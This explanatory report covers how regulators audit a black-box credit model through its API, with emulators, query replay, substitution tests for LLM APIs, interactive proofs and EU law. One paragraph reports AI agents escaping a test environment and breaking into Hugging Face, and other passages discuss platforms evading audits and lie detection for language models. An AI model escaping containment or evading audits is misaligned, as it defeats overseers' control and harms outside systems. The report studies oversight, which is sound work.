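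The paper extends the conclusion to models that can fit any answers on the audited cases and still be accurate elsewhere, as many large models can. It also measures the spread for 500 configurations of four common kinds of model, with random audits of a tenth of each dataset. On the income data and a small dataset of students, the most flexible tree-based models had a spread close to the maximum. The configurations that predicted best were much easier to audit, with a spread near zero on the income and COMPAS data. But a platform that wanted to be hard to audit could pick the configuration with the largest spread, losing less than 1% in accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and kind of model.

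The emulator's error bound still holds for the model that answered the test queries, and active selection can still reduce the number of queries needed to fit the tree. But this result means that a small, readable tree gives no protection against later changes. The version space has to include every model the lender might run, including those the regulator can't read. Even if every small tree that fits the answers has a gap between 7 and 9 points, the lender's next model could be a neural network with a gap of 20.

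The result also assumes that the platform never contradicts an earlier answer. Without that assumption, the stored answers would not constrain a later model. Ordinary retraining will usually change some old answers, so the spread applies to a platform that deliberately preserves them. To do that, the platform has to know which answers the regulator holds. If the regulator retrieved them privately from a large candidate set, as in R²esPIR, the platform would have to preserve its answers to the whole set.

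### Replaying stored queries

The regulator can enforce consistency by resending old queries. If a new model changes the decision for 1% of applicants, resending 300 randomly chosen stored queries has a 95% chance of showing at least one changed answer. The regulator should send different queries each day, so that 50 a day covers 300 in six days. Resending the same 50 every day is enough to notice a major update during data collection, but it has only a 40% chance of catching this smaller change, however many days the regulator continues.

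As with check queries, replaying 100 stored queries from each group has a 95% chance of catching a change that moves the gap by 3 points. If the API's answers vary at random, the regulator first has to measure how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same query.

A changed answer shows that the model has changed, but not whether the gap between groups has. The regulator can estimate the new gap by keeping the old tree and correcting its gap with the new model's answers to a fresh random sample. If the tree now disagrees with the lender's model on 5% of each group instead of 3%, the regulator needs about 960 queries per group instead of 580 for a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

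Replaying stored queries fails if the lender recognises them and returns the old answers. Fresh queries avoid this problem, but the regulator has no earlier answers to them, so it needs a reference model for comparison.

### Comparing an API with a reference model

Researchers have developed such comparisons for language models, because a company that sells access to an expensive model can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the task as a two-sample test. The auditor collects replies from the API and from a reference copy of the model and tests whether they come from the same distribution. Three later tests use different signals:

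| Test | Reference | Queries to the API | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity | Local copy | 100 | Detected 4-bit substitutes 39–64% of the time, 8-bit ones 5–13% |
| Knowledge-boundary fingerprints | Official API | 105–681 | Detected 155 of 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 trials |
| Betting, prepared for a particular substitute | Local copy | 23–50 (medians) | Raised the alarm when the real substitute was similar |
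| Betting, learning during the audit | Local copy | 36–218 (medians) | Raised the alarm without a guess about the substitute |

The query counts aren't directly comparable, because the researchers tested different models and substitutes.

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* sends each prompt to the API once and generates 100 replies to the same prompt with a local copy of the model. It scores each reply by how predictable its words are to the copy, then ranks the API's reply among the 100. If the API runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. The 4-bit and 8-bit substitutes in the table are versions of the model stored with less numerical precision to save money. Their detection rates are averages over all shares of substituted replies, from none to all. For the 8-bit versions, the detection rate was only slightly above the test's 5% false-alarm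 rate.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often answers these questions consistently, sometimes wrongly, and differently from other models. The auditor collects the answers from the official API and checks whether a reseller's API reproduces them. One audit costs at most about $0.67, excluding question preparation. In audits of real resellers, 7 of 28 endpoints were inconsistent with the official version, which justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the reseller substituted another model. The test is weaker if a reseller uses another model for only some requests. Even with two rounds of questions, it reached a 95% detection rate only when the share of substituted requests was at least 15% to 55%, depending on the models.

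Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, treats the audit as a series of bets. For each prompt, the auditor has one reply from the API and eight from a local copy, and bets on which of the nine is the API's. If the models are identical, no strategy does better than chance on average, so an auditor who starts with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every query, and stop and report a change as soon as it reaches £20. Choosing prompts according to which earlier bets had won reduced the number of queries by up to 61%. However, when the API gave the original model's most common replies more often, a strategy prepared for a particular substitute never detected the change, while strategies that learned during the audit detected it after 78 to 130 queries.

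### Why an emulator can't simply replace the copy

The tests that use a local copy check whether the API and the reference are identical. A regulator's emulator was never identical to the lender's model, so with enough queries such a test will flag a lender that has changed nothing. A decision tree is the extreme case because it gives every disagreement a probability of zero, so the first disagreement ends the test. At a disagreement rate of 3%, that takes about 33 queries on average.

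An emulator that predicts probabilities lasts longer. Bortolato shows that a persistent error in the reference can't raise a false alarm much before

ln(1/α) / δ queries,

where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and δ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per query. For one input, the divergence is the sum over all answers of P × ln(P/Q), where P is the API's probability of that answer and Q the emulator's. If the API approves with probability 60% and the emulator predicts 55%, δ is about 0.005. With α at 5%, a false alarm is then unlikely before about 590 queries. A short check might be safe, but monthly monitoring would eventually accuse an honest lender.

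The official API sometimes gives answers that don't match its stored ones, so Fang and colleagues measure how often this happens and flag a reseller only if its mismatch rate is significantly above a 99% upper limit on that rate. A regulator could allow for an imperfect emulator in the same way, using the emulator's disagreement rate. In the earlier example, the tree disagreed with the lender on 34 of 1,160 test applicants, or 2.9%, which gives a 99% upper limit of about 4.3%. If the regulator later queries 1,000 fresh applicants, again half from each group, 55 or more disagreements would be evidence of a change. The disagreement rate would have to reach about 6% for the test to have an 80% chance of flagging a change, so it is much less sensitive than replay.

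It also misses a new model that disagrees with the tree as often as the old one did, but about different people. If the main concern is the gap, the regulator should use a similar number of fresh queries to correct the tree again, because that gives the new gap directly.

### An emulator supplied by the platform

The lender might offer to build the emulator itself. It can query its own model without limit, so its tree may be more faithful than any the regulator could build. But a tree that closely matches the model overall can still make the model look fairer than it is. The regulator should therefore test a supplied tree with its own queries before relying on it.

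Before choosing those queries, the regulator should record a cryptographic fingerprint of the tree, along with the date and the version of the target it imitates. Otherwise the lender could wait to see which applications exposed errors and correct the tree for those alone. The regulator needs to test any revised tree on a new random sample, and to apply stricter limits if the lender keeps submitting revisions.

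The most important check is the mean residual in each group. The fine tree described earlier had 99.2% fidelity but showed no gap, although the lender's gap was 8 points. A random sample of 500 applicants from the whole population would contain only four disagreements on average, so the regulator might accept the tree. A sample of 500 from group B would contain 40 on average, all of them applicants the tree wrongly approved, and the expected mean residual would be 8 points. The earlier correction for mean residuals then works regardless of who built the tree.

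Matching residuals don't show that the tree gives the right reasons, so the regulator should also change applicants' postcodes and compare the effect on both models, as described earlier. The absence of postcodes from a supplied tree shouldn't reassure the regulator. Dai and colleagues point out that an explanation can attribute the influence of a sensitive characteristic to another input correlated with it.

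The regulator should also fit its own tree to answers it collected itself. Suppose this tree differs from the lender's decisions on 7% of applicants and the supplied tree on only 1%. The regulator runs both trees on 10,000 applications, without querying the API, and finds 700 on which they differ. Since the only answers are "approve" and "refuse", exactly one tree matches the lender's decision on each of these. The regulator sends 200 of them to the API, and its answers match the supplied tree on about 186 and the regulator's tree on about 14. If most of those 14 are group B applicants from the same few postcodes, the regulator has probably found a rule that the supplied tree leaves out.

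This comparison can't reveal cases that both trees get wrong, so it doesn't replace the random test. A difference between the trees isn't a sign of bad faith either, since trees fitted honestly to the same model often use different splits.

### Interactive proofs

With a supplied emulator, the platform does the fitting and the regulator does the testing. In an interactive proof, an untrusted party does most of the testing as well, in a way that lets the auditor catch false claims. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, apply the idea to audits. A simple version works as follows:

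1. The platform fixes its model and claims a rate, such as "the model approves 57% of group B".
2. The auditor draws a random sample of applications and sends it to the platform.
3. The platform runs the model on the whole sample and returns the answers.
4. The auditor checks that the answers average about 57%, then runs the model itself on a few randomly chosen applications and compares the results.

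With 2,400 applications, the sampling error is at most 2 points with 95% confidence. To hide another 2 points, the platform would have to misreport at least 2% of the answers, and 150 spot checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer. In general, let g be the difference between the error an honest claim may have and the error the audit must reject. The platform's work grows as 1/g² and the auditor's as 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that these growth rates are the best possible. Their full protocol also reduces how much data the platform has to send. The platform reports a total for the sample and then for each half. The auditor follows a random path through smaller and smaller parts down to one application, checking at each step that the totals add up.

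A claim about a supplied emulator would fit this format too, because "the tree and the target disagree on at most 1% of group B" is a rate. The platform could compare the tree and the target on thousands of applications, and the regulator could recheck a few hundred. This saves little if API queries are cheap, but much more if a person has to make each evaluation, for example by judging whether a letter is rude. The platform's judges and the auditor's will then sometimes disagree, and the protocol works only if g is more than twice their average disagreement. If they disagree about 3% of letters, g must be above 6 points.

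Calculating an approval gap requires four certified rates: each group's share of applicants, and the share of applicants who are approved members of each group. Small groups require more spot checks. If group B is 10% of applicants, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the share who are approved members of group B becomes an error of 2 points in group B's approval rate. The number of spot checks therefore rises from about 150 to 1,500, unless the auditor can sample group B directly.

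The proofs don't reduce the number of real applications the auditor has to collect, which still grows as 1/g². A regulator that kept last year's applications already has the ones it needs. Without such records, both sides could use a public program that generates artificial applicants. A public random value, such as a lottery result drawn after the platform has fixed its model, would select the applicants. The platform could then evaluate them once, and any number of auditors could check its claims with little computation.

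Such a certificate covers only the artificial population. Even if the artificial and real populations are within a total variation distance of 0.01, a group that makes up 10% of the artificial population could have an approval rate up to 22 points higher or lower in the real one.

The certificate is also valid only for the model that the platform fixed at the start, so a new model needs a new certificate. The proofs do not cover a platform that can change its model after learning the audit set. Couteau and colleagues consider closing this gap one of the most important directions for further work, and combining their proofs with manipulation-proof auditing could be one way to do it. For now, a regulator that accepts the certificate still has to replay queries to check whether the lender is using the same model.

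## What an emulator's findings are worth to a regulator

A court may accept that an emulator is 97% faithful and still ask why it should judge the lender by a different model's behaviour. Le Merrer and colleagues use French law as an example to divide audits into two forms, and this objection applies to only one of them.

### Two forms of audit

In a "Bobby" audit, named after the police officer on patrol, the auditor checks a precise rule against the target's own answers. Suppose a flight-search site claims to list flights by price. The rule for any two flights in the results is

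if flight i comes before flight j, then cost(i) ≤ cost(j).

A single dearer flight listed above a cheaper one breaks the rule, and the auditor needs to show only that search and its results.

In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor has no such rule to check. The site may say only that it ranks flights by "relevance". The auditor collects many of the site's answers, trains a surrogate on them and studies the surrogate to find out, for example, whether the site favours an airline it does business with. An audit that relies on an emulator is a Sherlock audit in which the surrogate's error has been measured.

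Le Merrer and colleagues think a Bobby result should carry the same weight as an observation made by hand, because a person can repeat the search and see the same thing. They expect a Sherlock result to carry little weight, since "every statement made on the surrogate is an assumption". No court had ruled on the question when they wrote, and they compare the possible outcomes to DNA evidence, which is strong in a paternity case but often only supporting in a criminal trial. An error bound answers part of the objection, because the court can see how often the emulator is wrong, but a judge still doesn't have to accept the emulator.

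A court decides whether to admit evidence before weighing it, and a Bobby audit can be riskier than a Sherlock audit at this stage because it often uses real people's data, which privacy law protects. A Sherlock audit can use invented inputs instead. French civil courts generally reject illegally obtained evidence unless the violation was necessary and proportionate. Regulators acting within their statutory powers avoid most of this risk, but outside researchers don't.

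### Confirming a finding on the lender's API

The regulator can avoid relying on the emulator in court by using it only to find suspected breaches, then confirming each one on the target. Suppose the emulator penalises the listed postcodes. The regulator turns this into a rule:

if two applications differ only in their postcode, they get the same decision.

Anti-discrimination associations test nightclubs in much the same way, by comparing how door staff treat people who differ only in skin colour.

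The regulator first fixes how it will choose the replacement postcode, for example by taking the nearest unlisted one. From last year's refused applicants in the listed postcodes, it picks 100 whom the emulator would approve at the replacement address. It sends each application to the API with the original postcode and with the replacement, then repeats this on another day in case the answers vary. Suppose 64 of the refusals become approvals both times. The regulator has 64 confirmed violations, each documented by the two applications and the API's answers. The emulator was wrong about the other 36 applicants, but that doesn't weaken the 64, because the evidence for them comes from the lender's API.

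The figure of 64% doesn't show how common the problem is, since the emulator chose the applicants. For that, the regulator needs a random sample:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 520 |
| Refused, and living in a listed postcode | 20 | 240 |
| Of those, approved with the replacement postcode | 5 | 60 |
| Approval rate with replacement postcodes | 60.5% | 58% |

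Replacing the postcodes reduces the gap from 8 points to 2.5, so the postcodes account for about 5.5 points of it, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. The regulator should also replace the postcodes of approved applicants, in case some lose their approval.

The pairs prove that postcodes change decisions, but not that this is illegal. Le Merrer and colleagues warn that anyone who translates a law into a technical rule has to interpret it, and a judge may interpret the law differently. The lender might also have a lawful reason for using postcodes. Even if the rule held for all 300 randomly chosen pairs, the regulator could say only that violations probably affect fewer than 1% of such applicants.

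### What the law lets a regulator demand

The EU's strongest powers of access cover general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has requested is not enough. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

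The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can request, including the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify its state while it runs. The Commission can request all the access that the provider's employees have, and more. It can set a minimum speed for the API, which matters to anyone who needs thousands of answers. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluation, which makes it harder for the provider to learn what the evaluators are looking for. The provider could still send their queries to a different model, so the evaluators would still need a second source of answers.

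None of this applies to the lender, whose model does one job. The AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a different set of powers applies. For regulated financial institutions, the national financial supervisor generally holds these powers (Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke, 2024, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*). It can demand documentation and the data used to develop the system. *Article 74* sets two further conditions for access to source code: the code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A well-documented emulator audit that ended in "undecided" might help to meet the second condition.

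For now, however, the supervisor can't hold the lender to the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, the first set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Until the duties apply, the supervisor has to rely on discrimination law and its ordinary powers over lenders. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus extended the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. That may help companies measure their own gaps, which they can't do without knowing each applicant's group.

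The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 72 lets the Commission order them to provide access to and explain their databases and algorithms. Article 40 requires them to explain on request how they design and test their algorithms, and Article 37 requires an independent audit every year.

US law offers much less. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but defines the term narrowly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes what happened in 2026 after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven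 questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

### Keeping the emulator confidential

An emulator is a partial copy of a proprietary model, so it needs protection. A competitor that obtained the emulator of a lender's model could imitate the lender's policy without paying to develop its own, and applicants could learn which details to misstate to get a loan. The query log needs the same protection, because anyone who has it can train another copy and because it contains applicants' personal details.

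Some AI providers' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. A decision tree built for a regulator's audit doesn't compete with the provider's model, but a provider might still use such terms against an outside auditor. Le Merrer and colleagues note that YouTube's terms go further and generally prohibit automated access. A regulator is safer relying on a legal power or a written agreement than on an ordinary customer's account. The authorisation should also cover queries sent through ordinary accounts, since the regulator may need to query a platform without being identified.

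The regulator can publish the gap, its margin of error and the number of confirmed violations while keeping the emulator's thresholds secret. The European Commission requires outside experts who evaluate general-purpose models to keep what they see confidential and to maintain appropriate security throughout their appointment.

### Measuring the gap without a copy

A regulator that needs only the gap can estimate it without making a copy. The paired queries described earlier, from the September 2026 paper *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, return only the difference between two decisions (+1, 0 or −1). The auditor uses these answers to learn a "bias probe", a function that predicts the difference for any pair with one applicant from each group. The algorithm sends a pair to the platform only if the candidate functions that fit the answers so far give different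 predictions for it. The estimated gap is the average of the finished probe's predictions.

The probe can also show where the gap is concentrated, for example among pairs in which both applicants earn about £30,000. The paper warns against reading this pattern as the effect of income on the decision.

The paper proves a lower bound on the number of queries. To learn a probe that is wrong about at most a share ε of pairs, the auditor needs at least on the order of

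min(s, 1/(2ε)) queries.

Here s measures the number of separate places where a difference could go undetected. It is the largest number of pairs for which the candidate functions include one that departs from a common baseline on the first pair alone, another on the second alone, and so on. With ε at 1%, the error in the gap is at most 2 points, because each wrong prediction can be off by 2. The second term is then 50. Suppose 50 kinds of pair each make up 2% of the population, and a lender might treat the groups differently in any one of them. The auditor has to query all 50 kinds to rule out a difference. Another term in the full bound grows with the variety of the candidate functions, so a complicated lender can require many more queries.

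A second theorem concerns how much the answers reveal about the model. Suppose someone has a list of candidate models and a list of permitted pairs, and wants to know whether some set of at most B of those pairs would identify the platform's model, whichever candidate it is. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

This protects the platform less than it may seem to. The theorem is about the hardest cases and exact identification, and a competitor may be content with an approximate copy. The answers also reveal more than a difference. An answer of +1 means that the lender approved the group A applicant and refused the group B applicant, so it discloses both decisions, and so does −1. With approval rates of 60% and 52%, the chance that a random pair does this is

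0.60 × 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.52 = 49.6%.

In the paper's experiments, paired answers revealed much less about the model's identity than individual answers did. The paper measures this in bits, so narrowing 1,000 candidate models to 20 counts as log₂(1,000/20), or 5.6 bits.

A more robust version of the algorithm queries several similar pairs and takes the most common answer. When a simulated platform tampered with each answer with 40% probability, the error on the COMPAS data rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The method assumes that each answer is more likely to be true than false, so a second model that always returns the same false answer for certain applicants would defeat it.

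Bias probes can't replace the postcode test above, which compares two applications from the same person.

### Which properties to regulate

A regulator that sees only a simplified version of a model has to decide what the simplification should preserve. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study this as a conflict of interest between a regulator and a company. The regulator can't take in the whole model, so it sets conditions on a simple summary, such as a linear regression on a few inputs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the company then chooses

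score = the part the regulator specifies + the remainder the company prefers.

In one example, a firm's summary of a hiring model covers university degrees but leaves out gaps in applicants' CVs. The manager who built the model can still mark people down for gaps. If gaps are more common among women, the model can still disadvantage them.

Blattner and colleagues tested four policies on credit-bureau data, with a lender's model trained on more than 200,000 borrowers and over 500 inputs:

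| Policy | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points |
| Lender may use only a simple model | 3.5 points |
| Complex model, regulated through the inputs that best summarise its scores | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, regulated through the inputs most related to group differences | Close to 0 |

Requiring lenders to use readable models achieved little, and the simple model was also considerably worse at predicting who would repay.

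An emulator fitted only for fidelity resembles the third policy. It keeps the inputs that matter most on average and may drop a postcode rule that affects few people. A regulator worried about group B should therefore include inputs that differ between the groups, even if they add little to overall fidelity. If the regulator knows each applicant's group, the best approach in Blattner and colleagues' model is to regulate the difference between groups directly. In the lender's case, the regulator would set the legal limit on that gap and use the emulator to explain it. The analysis assumes that the regulator's summary is accurate, so it doesn't cover a lender that falsifies its answers.

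### When to ask for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see inside a system and read the records of how its developers built it. Some of its reasons apply to emulators. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and may never trigger a rare failure. The auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately through an API. If a lender uses a hand-written filter to reject certain postcodes before its model sees the application, the emulator will show that those postcodes are penalised, but not whether the filter or the model is responsible. The lender's documents could quickly show which it is. This matters because the lender would need to delete a filter, but might have to retrain a model that had learned the penalty.

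*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* measured how much extra access helps an auditor. For each of three tasks, the researchers trained small neural networks to act as the auditor, and varied the number of queries, the size of the network and its level of access to the target. The deepest access included the target's hidden layers, the intermediate values it computes between input and answer. AUC, the ranking measure described earlier, is applied here to false and honest answers, and a score of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

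| Task | Benefit of more queries or examples | Benefit of more access |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between groups | Error falls by 4–10 points | Error falls by 1–3 points |
| Detecting answers that belong to a different input | Little beyond about 100 queries per model | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detecting lies by language models | AUC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | AUC rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, little after that |

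To address the gap, a regulator negotiating with a platform should ask for more queries before it asks for the model's internals. To check whether the answers are genuine, it needs either the internals or a second source. The first two rows come from small artificial classifiers with five inputs, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a real lender's model. Even with full access, the lie detectors' average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data.

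Platforms have good reasons to resist giving auditors access to a model's internals. If the weights leak, anyone can run the model, which can expose the company's trade secrets and give criminals a version without safeguards. Casper and colleagues acknowledge these risks and propose three protections. An API can let auditors test the internals without copying them. Auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and laws can set penalties for leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk to about the level posed by a company's own employees. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build an API that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit, since some internal values would allow an outsider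 to reconstruct the weights.

An emulator is still useful when a regulator has deeper access to the model. A regulator can't read a neural network's lending policy from its weights, and in Liu and Yang's experiment, access to the weights barely improved the formulas. A sensible order is to start with the API, ask for documents about whatever the emulator finds, and request source code or weights if the documents don't resolve the question.

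### What the audit report should state

The platform's experts will look for weaknesses in the report. In the EU's proceedings against providers of general-purpose models, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can inspect most of the file. They should be able to repeat every step. For the lender, the main entries might be:

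| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the approval gap between groups A and B exceed 5 points? |
| Population | All 100,000 of last year's applicants, 10,000 of them in group B |
| Dates | Queries sent 2–20 March; 300 replayed on the last day with no changed answers |
| Access | API decisions only; the lender knew that the regulator was asking |
| Query log | 3,000 queries for fitting, 1,160 for testing, and separate lists for check queries and postcode pairs, each with input, answer, time, settings and model version |
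| Emulator | Decision tree with 15 questions, chosen from six candidates before testing |
| Error bound | Corrected gap of 8 points, plus or minus 2, with 95% confidence |
| Tests | 34 disagreements in 1,160 test queries; 64 of 100 suspected postcode effects confirmed on the API |
| Honesty | 150 check queries in each group matched applicants' decision letters |
| Verdict | In breach |

The report should include failed tests and how many emulators the regulator tried. Casper and colleagues also want every audit to state what access the auditors had, since readers can't otherwise tell which problems the audit could have missed.

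Assumptions about the lender's honesty need the most care because some findings depend on them more than others. If the lender had shown the regulator a fairer model than the one it uses for customers, the finding of breach would still stand, but a finding that the lender ignores applicants' job categories would no longer be supported, because the customer model might use them.
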